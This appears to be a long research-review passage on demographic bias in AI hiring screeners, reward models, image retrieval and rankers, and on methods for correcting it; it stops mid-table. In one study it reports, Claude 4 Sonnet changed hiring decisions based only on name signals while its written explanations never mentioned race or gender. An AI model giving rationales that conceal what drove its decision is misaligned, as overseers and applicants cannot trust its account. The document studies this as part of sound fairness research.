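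| Applicant | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, compared with a man | +3% | +13% |
| Black, compared with White | +2% | +10% |
| Disabled, compared with not disabled | −3% | −8% |

Post-training made the advantages of women and Black applicants about five times as large, and the disadvantage of disabled applicants two and a half times as large. But the base models chose almost at random, with little regard to qualifications, and post-training also multiplied the weight of every qualification by 3.4 to 4.5. Relative to the weight of qualifications, the advantages of women and Black applicants therefore grew by between a tenth and a half, and the disadvantage of disabled applicants shrank.

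Applicants face the full effect, however large it is relative to the effect of qualifications. But the relative size matters for finding the cause, because much of the increase may come from the models becoming more decisive. The base models already leaned slightly towards women and Black applicants, which counts against the idea that web data made models favour White men and post-training reversed it.

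*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) reports a similar test on ten other pairs of models, but used names to suggest race and gender. The effects were smaller and less consistent. Post-training raised callbacks for Black and female applicants by 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points, and the race effect almost vanished when Gemma 3 and Granite 4 were excluded. The base versions of those two models had put Black applicants at a disadvantage of about 7 points, which post-training removed. The reversal may therefore occur in some models and not others. The first study may also have found stronger effects because it stated race and gender outright, which could prompt an assistant to apply what it learned about fairness.

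The clearest change was in age. Post-training lowered callbacks for applicants over 45, compared with those under 35, in eight of the ten models, and by 3.6 points overall. For Granite 4, the gap went from zero to 10 points. The researchers signalled age only by graduation year, so older applicants had the same jobs and skills as younger ones despite their extra years. A model that had become better at judging careers might score them lower for having progressed more slowly. In the earlier ChatGPT test, where older applicants scored higher, age usually came with more experience.

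Post-training also made the models agree more. The share of cases in which at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the other applicant rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. Bone and colleagues attribute most of this increase to better agreement about qualifications, but greater agreement also spreads any bias the models share. The rate was 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones. An older applicant rejected by one employer's model is therefore less likely to do better with another employer's model.

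Few developers release enough to trace such changes to a particular training step, but the research institute AI2 does for Olmo 3, its family of open models. The intermediate versions suggest that the age bias arose in supervised fine-tuning, the step in which a model learns from example answers. Wang and colleagues looked for a cause of the disability penalty in the safety-related examples. Disability came up in 4.6% of them, race in 5.1% and gender in 5.8%. Examples with arguments for a group's equality were 34% less common for disability than for gender, and 40% less common than for race.

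The proposed cause is plausible, but comparing three groups in one model family cannot establish it. Retraining Olmo 3 with more examples about disability would test it directly, and the data needed for this is public.

### Reward models and dialect

Post-training often relies on a reward model, which learns to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Developers then train the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Because a reward model ranks answers, it can have the same kinds of bias as a model that ranks web pages.

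In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language (also called African American English). They took 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and used software to rewrite them with the dialect's grammar and pronunciation. On average, the models picked the better answer 4 percentage points less often after the rewriting, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17. When a prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in standard English, one model scored a refusal higher. When the prompt was changed to "What my partner iPhone PIN?", the same model scored the answer "1234" higher.

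All 17 models also gave higher scores to answers in standard English, even when the prompt was in African American Language. An assistant trained with them would learn to reply to everyone in standard English. The study did not test whether such an assistant would also give a lower rank to posts or job applications written in the dialect.

Rewriting answers in the dialect may have exaggerated these effects. Speakers of the dialect had rated the pronunciation changes as only moderately natural, and one rewritten answer contains "uploat". On 2,365 pairs of texts written or translated by people, six models preferred standard English, nine preferred African American Language and two showed no clear preference. That test was also imperfect because the texts were mostly tweets with no prompt. Adding the same number of meaningless misspellings to the standard English answers would show how much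 of the drop comes from unusual spelling.

Mire and colleagues suggest that the skew arises partly because reward models' training data contains too little of the dialect. Pretraining may also contribute, since filters such as C4's blocklist had already removed a large share of the dialect's pages from web text.

Reward models inherit some preferences from pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found systematic differences in values between reward models built on Llama and those built on Gemma, two families of pretrained models. The differences remained when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled for the source and amount of preference data. The study measured values in general, not the treatment of demographic groups, but its findings mean that a bias that first appears in post-training may come partly from web text, through the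 reward model that scored the answers.

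## Correcting the training data

A team that has traced part of a skew to its data can change the data and retrain the model. The options range from deleting a few words to collecting a different dataset. Each one removes a particular statistical pattern, so a correction that works as designed can still leave the ranking skewed by another pattern.

### Removing identifiers

The simplest correction is to delete anything that directly indicates a person's group, such as names, pronouns, photographs and words like "waitress". This requires only word lists and software that recognises names. It is meant to reduce association bias, since a model cannot learn to link a hiring decision to a word that has been removed from its training data. It fails when the remaining text contains proxies for the group, as in the model-written resumes from which a classifier correctly guessed gender 81% of the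 time.

Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, measured how much gender information remains in real resumes. They used 709,000 resumes from applicants to eight US IT firms, along with each applicant's stated gender and whether the firm called back. Because men and women often apply for different jobs, they paired men's resumes with women's that had the same degree and field, similar skills, and amounts of experience that differed by no more than two years. This left 174,000 resumes from each gender.

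They then trained classifiers to predict gender and scored them by AUROC, the probability that a classifier rates a randomly chosen woman as more likely to be female than a randomly chosen man. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

| Removed from the resumes | Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Word counts | 0.85 |
| Names, email addresses and links | Word counts | 0.78 |
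| Gendered words as well | Word counts | 0.75 |
| Hobbies as well | Word counts | 0.75 |
| The same | BigBird | 0.82 |
| The 10,000 most revealing terms as well | BigBird | 0.72 |
| The 40,000 most revealing terms as well | BigBird | 0.54 |

BigBird, a language model for long documents, uses context as well as word counts. On the same text, it recovered most of the information that the simpler classifier could no longer detect after the deletions. The most revealing words included "Wellesley", the name of a women's college, and "scout", but also "pediatric", "mechanical" and "forklift", which an employer may have good reason to look for.

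To measure how the deletions affected screening, Parasurama and Sedoc trained another model to predict callbacks from the resume and the job details. It performed as well as before until the deletions lowered the gender AUROC to about 0.7. Further deletions made its predictions worse, and it was useless by the time gender was almost impossible to guess.

The researchers deleted the 40,000 terms only from the test resumes and did not retrain either model. A gender classifier trained on the shortened resumes could learn to use other clues, so 0.54 probably understates how well gender can be recovered. A retrained screening model might also lose less of its ability to predict callbacks. The study did not measure whether the deletions changed women's share of the top applicants.

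Ethnic origin is at least as hard to hide. *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026) notes that many retrieval systems already exclude names and photographs, but that foreign schools and career paths can still reveal a candidate's ethnic origin.

A milder correction for image captions is to keep the picture and replace gendered words, such as "she" or "gentleman", with neutral ones. When Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tried this, it had little effect on the model's general quality. Whether it reduces bias is less certain, since neutral captions had inconsistent effects in the earlier fine-tuning experiments.

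### Reweighting and resampling

Reweighting keeps every item but makes some count for more during training. Take 1,000 images with "nurse" in the caption, 80% of them showing women, in a dataset where women are 45% of the people. Each group's weight is its share of the whole dataset divided by its share of the nurse images:

women: 0.45 / 0.80 = 0.5625

men: 0.55 / 0.20 = 2.75

After weighting, the 800 women in the nurse images count as 450 and the 200 men as 550. Women's share of the nurse images then equals their share of the dataset, so the odds ratio falls from 4.9 to 1 and the predicted score gap for "nurse" disappears.

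The price is a less reliable sample. A standard formula gives the number of equally weighted images that would carry the same amount of information:

effective sample = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 1,000² / (800 × 0.5625² + 200 × 2.75²) ≈ 566

The 200 pictures of men now carry more than half of the total weight. If many of them come from one stock-photo agency, the model will learn how that agency portrays male nurses. Resampling achieves the same balance by discarding images instead. Keeping all 200 pictures of men and a random 164 of the women also gives 45% women, but leaves only 364 pictures.

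Both methods need a group label for every item. Girrbach and colleagues made such labels for LAION-400M and release them only on request, because of the risks of labelling people by ethnicity. Errors in the labels weaken the correction. If a classifier mislabels 5% of women as men and 5% of men as women, weights based on its labels leave women at 54% of the nurse images instead of the intended 45%.

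Data can also be balanced overall but imbalanced within subsets. Suppose 90% of the women in the nurse images are on a hospital ward, while 60% of the men are in studio portraits. After weighting, women are 65% of the nurses on wards and 12% of those in portraits. If women are 45% of the people in each setting across the dataset, a model that recognises settings will still rank ward photographs of women higher for "nurse".

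Reweighting captions that contain "nurse" to balance gender does not affect captions that contain "scrubs" or "hospital" but not "nurse". If those captions mostly describe pictures of women, a model that has learned to place the three words close together will still associate pictures of women with "nurse". An engineer can balance "scrubs" and "hospital" too, but each added word makes it harder to find weights that balance them all.

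### Balancing a billion image-caption pairs

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues ran the largest test of data balancing, training more than 150 CLIP models on balanced and unbalanced web data. Their algorithm, Multi-Modal Moment Matching (M4), targets both representation bias and association bias.

1. Software labels every pair for gender and occupation, once from the picture and once from the caption. The algorithm treats the two sets of labels separately, because opposite biases in pictures and captions could cancel out in a merged label.
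2. The researchers choose a target share π for each group and a small limit for each remaining bias.
3. The algorithm goes through the pairs one by one and gives each a weight q between 0 and 1. Pairs that add to a bias still above its limit get lower weights.
4. After each pair, the algorithm adjusts the penalty on every bias, and the penalties settle as it works through the data.
5. The final dataset keeps each pair with probability q.

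For a group and an occupation, the two conditions are that the averages of q × (s − π) and q × (s − π) × y are both close to zero. Here s is 1 if the pair shows the group and 0 otherwise, and y is 1 if it shows the occupation and 0 otherwise. The nurse weights satisfy the second condition because the women contribute 800 × 0.5625 × 0.55 = 247.5 and the men contribute 200 × 2.75 × (−0.45) = −247.5, which cancel out. Because q cannot exceed 1, M4 balances the data by discarding pairs, and it kept 90% of them.

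A second version of the dataset also removed links between gender and 42 proxies suggested by a language model, such as "briefcase", "scrubs" and "computer". Each CLIP model was then trained on a billion image-text pairs from WebLI, a dataset Google collected from the web.

Balancing the data worked well against representation bias. The test compared the probabilities that the models gave the labels "man" and "woman" on 8,000 general photographs, which should be equal when a picture gives no clue. Balanced data brought the probabilities closer together, and balancing the proxies often helped further. The data the models saw in the last 10% of training largely determined the result, so a short fine-tuning run on balanced data was enough.

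This success may not improve image search much. The test compares two captions for one picture, whereas a search compares many pictures for one query. If a model raises the score for "man" by the same amount on every picture, the test will detect a large bias, but the order of the results for "man", "woman" or "nurse" will not change.

Association bias, which does affect that order, was harder to remove. Balancing gender against occupation reduced it, but adding the proxies undid some of the gain, probably because the algorithm could not meet all the conditions at once. The bias changed gradually with the share of training that used balanced data, whether that data came first or last. A brief correction at the end is therefore not enough, and Alabdulmohsin and colleagues recommend using balanced data from the start. The experiments in which a few hundred fine-tuning images overwrote a bias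 do not contradict this, because those images were labelled for the attribute being tested.

They also trained SigLIP, a later CLIP-style model from Google, on a filtered part of WebLI, with and without balancing. The model was then given a random picture of a man and one of a woman, and had to pick which showed a person with a given occupation. The table shows the difference between how often it picked the man and how often it picked the woman, for the occupation where that difference was largest.

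| Pictures | Unbalanced data | Balanced data, including proxies |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 points | 29.9 points |
| UTKFace | 38.2 points | 33.7 points |
| MIAP | 28.4 points | 20.5 points |

On FairFace, the model chose the favoured gender 65% of the time after correction, down from 69%. Choosing between two pictures is a ranking of two items, so this test is more relevant to search than the others, although the study did not test rankings of longer lists of people. Label errors and unlisted proxies are likely reasons why most of the skew remained. According to the paper's causal analysis, balancing an incomplete set of proxies can even strengthen a link.

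Across the CLIP models, balancing improved image classification but made retrieval worse. Retrieval probably suffered because M4 had removed about a quarter of the pictures labelled "adult". Losing these pictures does little harm on ImageNet, a classification test with few people in it, but about 40% of the pictures in the COCO retrieval test have captions that mention people. Dropping pictures of people at random produced the same pattern, which is good evidence for this explanation.

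Retrieval improved in the SigLIP test, where the share of COCO pictures with a correct caption in the top five rose from 86.0% to 87.1%. Accuracy on ImageNet also rose, from 77.0% to 77.5%. These models had a different loss function, cleaner data and ten times as much training, so the test does not show which of the three prevented a drop in retrieval quality.

*SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) applied M4's filtering at a larger scale, in a Google training run of 40 billion examples. Representation bias in the large model fell from 35.5% to 7.3%, meaning it preferred "man" for about 57% of random objects, down from about 86%. SigLIP 2 also had new training tasks and a new mix of languages, so balancing may not explain the whole drop. The paper reports no figure for association bias.

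### Adding copies with the attribute swapped

Counterfactual augmentation changes the items. Software copies each text and swaps the words that indicate a group, so that "she" becomes "he" and "mother" becomes "father". *FairLangProc* (2025) describes a one-sided version, which replaces the original with the copy, and a two-sided version, which keeps both. The two-sided version gives the swapped words equal counts in every context, which removes representation and association bias for those words. The method needs a list of word pairs but no labels for the authors.

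Proxies also remain after two-sided copying, but for a different reason. Suppose an employer called back 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 equally qualified women. After copying, there are 200 resumes with "he" and 200 with "she", and each set has 60 callbacks, so the pronoun no longer predicts callbacks. But a phrase that only women used still has a callback rate of 20% in both sets. A model trained on this data can therefore penalise the phrase while ignoring the pronoun.

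Swapping words from a list also produces bad text. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) has a language model pick the most natural replacement from a list of candidates. For "young" in "The young researcher presented innovative findings", the candidates include "oldmen", "geezer" and "hoary", and the recommended choice is "senior". The result is natural English, but a senior researcher has a higher rank, so the swap changes the person's job as well as their age.

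Some swaps make no sense. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of language models that sort emergency patients by urgency, swapped gender in 9,346 cases but left out 22 that involved pregnancy, prostate trouble and similar conditions. Training data needs the same exclusions. The effect of a swap also depends on the language. English marks gender in few words, so English profiles in the hiring dataset often stayed almost the same after a gender swap. The researchers had to check the copies by hand for unintended changes.

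Recent results are encouraging but come from tasks other than ranking. A classifier in *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* (2025) was 7.2 percentage points more accurate for one gender than the other. Adding pronoun-swapped sentences cut the gap to 0.7 points but slightly lowered overall accuracy. Adding examples written by a language model instead cut the gap only to 1.9 points but gave the highest accuracy.

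Text written by language models can also bring bias back. In *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*, Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025) had a model write three generations of text, each based on the last. Bias that started low rose by 36%, and bias that started high fell by 26%, both moving towards the model's own level. A team that starts with well-balanced examples can therefore end up with a less balanced dataset. This matters for search because language models now write millions of training queries.

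Adding gender-swapped variants of the training text reduced bias in a later task by 91% on average, but it raised bias scores based on embeddings. A researcher who relied only on the embedding test would have rejected a correction that worked. Nobody in these studies trained a ranker on the swapped text, so it is still unknown whether the benefit carries over to search results.

### Choosing a ranker's wrong answers

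Text rankers learn from wrong answers as well as right ones, so the choice of wrong answers is another place to intervene. *A Light-weight Strategy for Restraining Gender Biases in Neural Rankers* (Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2022) changes only that choice. For each MS MARCO training query, the usual method takes the passages in BM25's top 1,000 that no one has judged relevant and draws 20 at random. The new method sorts the same pool by how many gendered words each passage contains, takes 12 from the top, and draws the other 8 at random. This trains the ranker to treat heavily gendered passages as usually wrong.

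The table shows the results on the 1,765 non-gendered queries from the 2020 experiment. MRR is mean reciprocal rank. Higher is better for NFaiRR, which measures neutrality, and values closer to zero are better for ARaB, which measures the lean towards men.

| Ranker | MRR | NFaiRR | ARaB (Boolean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.349 → 0.327 | 0.776 → 0.867 | 0.096 → 0.086 |
| DistilRoBERTa | 0.338 → 0.315 | 0.781 → 0.881 | 0.091 → 0.081 |
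| ELECTRA | 0.327 → 0.302 | 0.781 → 0.877 | 0.096 → 0.086 |

This test measured actual rankings, which became more neutral, but their lean towards men shrank by only about a tenth. On the 215 socially sensitive queries, BERT's neutrality rose from 0.878 to 0.955 while its lean stayed at 0.016. The method mostly pushes gendered passages of both kinds down the list rather than giving men and women equal space.

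It also reduces accuracy more than the paper's summary suggests. Bigdeli and colleagues report that BERT lost 2.8% of its MRR on the standard test queries, which was not statistically significant. On the non-gendered queries, the three rankers lost between 6.5% and 7.6%. A good answer to a neutral question can contain "he" or "she", and the ranker has learned to rank such answers lower. When more than 12 of the 20 wrong answers came from the gendered passages, the loss on the standard queries became significant too. Chen and colleagues likewise say that corrections for retrievers in general can require a lot of computation or trade accuracy for fairness.

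The relevance judgements that a ranker learns from can also be changed. In *De-Biasing Relevance Judgements for Fair Ranking*, Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues used balanced, matched pairs of queries about different genders, so that the ranker learned from comparable examples for each. They report that this significantly reduced rankers' stereotypical gender bias without changing the loss function. Both studies dealt only with gender.

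### Changing the filter or the collection

Since filters can drop one group more often than another, a team can also correct the filter. *FairDeDup* did this for the software that removes near-duplicate images from LAION-400M. Ordinary deduplication groups images by their CLIP embeddings and keeps one from each set of near-duplicates, which halves the dataset. To choose which image to keep, *FairDeDup* compares the images with 110 descriptions that combine age, gender, skin tone and ethnicity. It finds the description that the images kept so far match least, then keeps the image closest to that description.

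The software balances the images by gender separately within each of 50,000 clusters of similar images. Otherwise, it could make up for a shortage of female doctors by keeping more female nurses, which would balance the total but strengthen the stereotype.

The researchers trained a CLIP model on each version of the data and used each model to rank about 11,000 FairFace photographs for 240 phrases such as "a photo of a smart person". The table gives the average MaxSkew@1000, where lower is better.

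| Attribute | All the data | Ordinary deduplication | *FairDeDup* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.123 | 0.153 | 0.125 |
| Ethnicity | 0.432 | 0.401 | 0.372 |
| Age | 0.241 | 0.224 | 0.296 |

For gender, the new rule only undid the bias that deduplication had added. For ethnicity, it improved on the full dataset, reducing the most overrepresented group from about 54% above its expected share to about 45% above. Age skew got worse. The method also inherits CLIP's biases, because it uses CLIP to match pictures with descriptions. If CLIP has already put male and female dancers into separate clusters, choosing pictures within each cluster cannot balance them.

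Filters can only select from pages the crawl has collected, so the most fundamental correction is to change what is collected. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) found that at the scale of 100 billion examples, more data hardly improved results on common Western benchmarks but still improved them on tests of cultural diversity. They also found that quality filters, including CLIP, could reduce the cultural diversity of the data. *No Filter* (2024) studied models trained on different parts of WebLI, including a multilingual version with minimal filtering. Following that paper's advice, SigLIP 2 took 10% of its training pairs from non-English pages.

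Training on multilingual data greatly improves image search across languages. Tschannen and colleagues tested models with captions in 36 languages. The original SigLIP ranked the right picture first for 16.0% of the captions, compared with 50.0% for a version trained on multilingual data. That version was only slightly worse on English COCO captions, at 49.4% compared with 50.8%. SigLIP 2, whose training data includes a small share of non-English pages, reached 48.1% across the 36 languages and 55.4% on COCO.

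Broader data did not close every gap between groups. SigLIP 2's large model recognised household objects from around the world 55.2% of the time, compared with 52.1% for its predecessor. But when Tschannen and colleagues broke such results down by household income and by region, they found that the gaps had narrowed little, if at all.

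## Correcting the model

Correcting the data often left much of the skew in place, and many teams cannot correct the data because they build on a model that someone else pretrained. Developers can still change the training objective, edit a trained model's weights, give it different instructions, or reorder the list it returns.

### A penalty for unequal accuracy

A developer can add a measure of bias to the loss and have training lower that too. Li, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Debiasing Neural Retrieval via In-batch Balancing Regularization*, did this for a ranker that compares the embeddings of queries and passages:

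total loss = ranking loss + λ × fairness penalty

The constant λ sets how much accuracy training may give up for a smaller penalty.

The penalty compares correct answers about men with correct answers about women. Each MS MARCO query in the study has one correct passage and 199 wrong ones, and the study labels the correct passage male, female or neutral by counting its gendered words. The penalty starts from the share of wrong passages that score below the correct one. If correct passages about men outscore 80% of the wrong ones and those about women outscore only 70%, searchers will find good answers more easily when the answers mention men. Training cannot use this share directly, because it jumps whenever two passages swap places. Li and colleagues therefore multiply the square root of the share by the correct passage's score, which changes smoothly.

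They average this quantity over the male and female right passages in each batch of 150 queries, and use the squared t-statistic of the difference as the penalty:

penalty = (male mean − female mean)² / (male variance / male count + female variance / female count)

(The printed formula squares the difference once more, but the text describes a squared t-statistic.) Suppose the means are 0.80 and 0.70 and both variances are 0.04. With 90 male and 60 female passages, the penalty is 9.0. With only 6 female passages, it is 1.4, because a gap based on so few could easily be chance.

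The researchers tested the penalty on two small BERT models, averaging ten training runs.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between male and female answers in the share of wrong passages beaten | 0.005 → 0.001 | 0.043 → 0.000 |
| Queries with the right passage in the top ten | 35.7% → 34.9% | 42.9% → 36.5% |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.164 → 0.170 | 0.205 → 0.193 |
| RaB in the top ten (lean towards men) | 0.079 → 0.075 | 0.011 → 0.012 |

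The 80% reduction in bias that the paper reports for the smaller model started from a gap of only half a percentage point, measured on 126 queries, so there was little to correct. The larger model had a gap worth removing. The penalty removed it but also pushed the right passage out of the top ten for about one query in 16.

The larger model's bias towards men in the top ten passages did not decrease. This is unsurprising, because the penalty applies only to differences in how well right answers about men and women rank. It does not limit how many of the other nine passages are about men.

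A badly designed penalty can also do harm. Li and colleagues tried another version that compared every male answer in a batch with every female one and ignored group size. It raised the smaller model's gap from 0.005 to 0.034 and cut the share of queries with the right passage in the top ten by a third.

### Training against a gender classifier

Another approach is to remove gender information from the embeddings so that the ranker can't use it. Rekabsaz and colleagues tried this in the 2021 study that introduced the neutrality measure NFaiRR. A BERT ranker condenses a query and a passage into one embedding, and a final layer calculates relevance from it. The modified version, AdvBert, adds a small classifier that predicts from the same embedding whether the text contains gendered words.

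The classifier is trained as usual to predict gender from the embedding. Its training signal also passes back to the part of BERT that makes the embedding, but with the sign reversed, so changes that would have helped the classifier now hinder it. If the training works, the embedding loses the information the classifier uses to detect gender but keeps what the final layer uses to judge relevance.

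The method depends on training against a classifier that detects gender well. About 79% of the training texts contained no significant gender content, and a classifier trained on that mix detected gender poorly, so reversing its signal removed very little. The researchers had to build a training set with equal numbers of gendered and non-gendered texts.

The table shows results on the 215 socially sensitive queries. NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain) measures accuracy on a scale up to 1, with more credit for relevant passages ranked near the top.

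| | No correction | Mild correction | Strongest correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller BERT: neutrality | 0.850 | 0.888 | 0.915 |
| Smaller BERT: NDCG | 0.211 | 0.212 | 0.173 |
| Larger BERT: neutrality | 0.854 | 0.900 | 0.931 |
| Larger BERT: NDCG | 0.252 | 0.258 | 0.197 |

At full strength, the correction brought neutrality close to 0.948, the score of a random order, but NDCG fell by 18% and 22%. The mild versions kept more than half of the gain in neutrality with no measurable loss of accuracy. To find them, Rekabsaz and colleagues saved 160 versions of the smaller model and 80 of the larger one, at different stages and strengths of training, and chose among them using queries already labelled as sensitive. A team without such queries would have trouble knowing when to stop the correction.

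In a pilot, the researchers had deleted gendered words from the queries and passages, but this did not make the ranked lists more neutral. Training against a classifier evidently has an effect that deletion does not. However, the classifier learns only whether a text mentions gender, not which gender, so the training encourages the ranker to lower both kinds of gendered passage in the list. The method does not balance men against women, and the researchers did not report whether the lean towards men changed.

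### A ranker with an adjustable gender weight

Afzali and colleagues chose a type of language model in which gender is easier to isolate. Their ranker uses the Backpack design, which stores several vectors, called senses, for each word and represents a text as a weighted sum of them. The surrounding words change the weights but not the vectors.

To find the senses that carry gender, the researchers took pairs such as "he" and "she" or "man" and "woman" and calculated the cosine between the two words within each sense. A strongly negative average across the pairs means the sense places men's and women's words in opposite directions. The researchers then multiplied the two most gendered senses by a control weight before the model calculated relevance. A weight of 1 leaves the ranker unchanged.

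| Control weight | Mean reciprocal rank | NDCG | RaB (Boolean) | ARaB (Boolean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.334 | 0.402 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| 0.5 | 0.325 | 0.395 | 0.039 | 0.042 |

Halving the weight in the Backpack ranker reduced the bias towards men by 17% on one measure and 11% on the other, and lowered mean reciprocal rank by less than 3%. Bigdeli and colleagues achieved almost the same trade-off with BERT by changing the negative examples used to train it. The main advantage of the Backpack ranker is that an engineer can change the weight without retraining, and could use a different weight for each kind of query.

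Most of the gender bias remained, presumably because other senses, which the method does not change, also encode gender. The method depends on the Backpack design, so a team cannot add it to an existing ranker. At 170 million parameters, the Backpack ranker outperformed one of the same size built on GPT-2, so the design does not hurt performance at that scale. Nobody has shown whether that holds for models the size of current assistants.

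### Removing a direction from a trained model

Models often encode an attribute such as gender as a direction in their embeddings. Projection removes each embedding's component along that direction.

Suppose a model represents every applicant by two numbers. Applicants with men's names average (4, 2), and those with women's names average (1, 6).

1. Subtract one average from the other to get (3, −4), and divide by the length of that vector, 5. The gender direction is (0.6, −0.8).
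2. Find each applicant's component along it by multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding the results. A resume with a man's name at (3, 1) has a component of 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = 1. The same resume with a woman's name is at (0, 5) and has a component of −4.
3. Subtract the component times the direction. The first resume moves to (3, 1) − 1 × (0.6, −0.8) = (2.4, 1.8), and the second to (0, 5) + 4 × (0.6, −0.8) = (2.4, 1.8).

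Both copies are now at the same point, so no later calculation can tell them apart.

Removing the component sets it to zero, which may not be neutral. In this example the men's average has a component of 0.8 and the women's average −4.2, so at zero every applicant looks much more like a typical man than a typical woman. A variant called affine concept editing instead sets the component to the midpoint of the two averages, here −1.7, which moves both copies of the resume to (1.38, 3.16).

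In real models, a name does not shift every resume by the same amount in the same direction, so projecting out one direction leaves some information about gender. It also removes any other information that lies along that direction. If experience with machinery pointed partly the same way as men's names, the model would lose some of its ability to recognise that experience.

### Screening applicants under realistic conditions

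In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) used concept editing on language models that screen job applicants. They first checked whether simply telling the models not to discriminate would be enough.

They took 111 real information technology resumes, varied the names to suggest Black or White men or women, and asked each model whether to interview the applicant. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder of the law to several paragraphs on fair hiring. One instruction explicitly prohibited both discriminating against historically disadvantaged groups and favouring them.

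With bare prompts, the instructions worked and the gaps between groups were close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer would include, such as the company's name, the job location, and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With details about Meta, the gap for Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black applicants. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points. Across all settings, the gaps reached 12 points when averaged over the four instructions, and 15 points for some single instructions.

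Where gaps appeared, they favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men, although the gender gaps were generally smaller. This is the direction Gao and colleagues found in most newer models, but with much smaller gaps.

The researchers suspected that Meta's statements about diversity caused the gaps, but removing those statements left the gaps about the same size. The shortened text still listed "Give people a voice" and "Serve everyone" among the company's principles, so some cues remained. However, company details from General Motors and Palantir also produced gaps, so Meta's wording is an unlikely cause.

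Stricter selection may explain part of the increase. With bare prompts, the four open models accepted between 86% and 95% of applicants, so any preference could have little effect on who was accepted. With the company details, Mistral accepted only 40%. Similarly, the gaps in the commercial models disappeared when they were instructed to give brief reasons before the decision, but returned when they were also instructed to accept only the top 10% or so. Running the bare prompt with the same quota would show how much of the bias comes from selectivity alone.

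A model's explanations do not reveal the bias. Neither keyword searches nor a review by GPT-4o found any explanation that mentioned race or gender. Karvonen and Marks also looked at 63 resumes for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the demographic signals changed, and found no mention there. In one case, the model gave two explanations that each sound reasonable alone. It accepted "Tamika Williams" because the skills from a mostly military career were transferable, and rejected "Todd Baker", who had the identical resume, partly for a lack of experience at modern technology companies.

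### What editing the model achieved

For the four open models, Karvonen and Marks edited the activations, the lists of numbers that a language model calculates for each piece of text at each of its layers. They ran invented prompts about people of different races and genders through a model, averaged the activations for each group, and found a race direction and a gender direction at every layer. Before scaling each direction to length 1, they divided each of its numbers by that number's usual spread, which reduced the damage to the Gemma 3 models. From then on, the program moved every activation to the midpoint along both directions:

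edited vector = vector − Σ (component − midpoint) × direction

The sum covers race and gender. After the edit, the gaps in realistic prompts were typically below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5.

That result is stronger than earlier work suggests. Karvonen and Marks cite a study of two small models in which a similar edit removed only about half of the racial bias and worked poorly when the prompt's format changed. In their own experiments, directions found with short invented prompts also worked on real resumes with long company descriptions.

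The corrections worked even when no name indicated race. The researchers added membership of an alumni network to anonymous resumes, from either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges. A college also suggests prestige and region, so this alone does not prove that the models had inferred race. But correcting the models with a race direction found without any mention of these colleges greatly reduced the gap, which is good evidence that the models had inferred race.

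The table shows the side effects. MMLU is a broad test of knowledge, and the acceptance rates come from the realistic prompts.

| Model | MMLU | Applicants accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to the correction of bias, but the edit also made Gemma 3 12B more lenient in general. If two equally large groups differ by 12 points and the edit brings both to the same rate somewhere between their original rates, the overall rate changes by at most 6 points. Gemma's rose by 13.5. An employer who uses a fixed threshold would have to adjust it.

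Setting the components to zero was worse. It worked for Mistral and Gemma 2 but left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

This edit requires access to the model's weights, so customers of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini cannot make it. The study covered two races and two genders, and any further attribute, such as age or disability, would need its own direction and test. All the decisions were yes or no, so it is still unknown whether the edit would also reduce bias in a ranked list of applicants.

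### Projection in a recommender

A language model that recommends films can infer a user's gender or age from what they have watched. In *Lightweight Fairness for LLM-Based Recommendations via Kernelized Projection and Gated Adapters*, Cui, Wang and Ning (2026) remove this information from the embedding that summarises the user's prompt. They train a simple classifier to predict the attribute, project out the direction it used, and repeat until the classifier can no longer predict the attribute well.

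A simple classifier finds only straight-line patterns, so the method first adds 4,096 extra features, each the cosine of a random mixture of the original numbers. Adding them makes curved patterns in the original embedding closer to straight. The method then keeps only the part of the projection that acts on the original numbers. In general, this part only shrinks the directions, because each direction lies partly in the extra features, though the paper treats it as removing them completely.

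Removing several attributes in this way can destroy much of what the recommender needs. A second component therefore sets the strength of each projection and adds small trained modules that restore useful information. Cui and colleagues call the sequence "erase-then-repair".

One correction method was tested on MovieLens with a recommender built on Llama 3.2 1B, which had to pick the film a user watched next from 100 candidates. Leakage is the average distance, in percentage points, between a classifier's AUROC and 0.5, the score expected from random guessing.

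| Attributes removed | Correct film in first place | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
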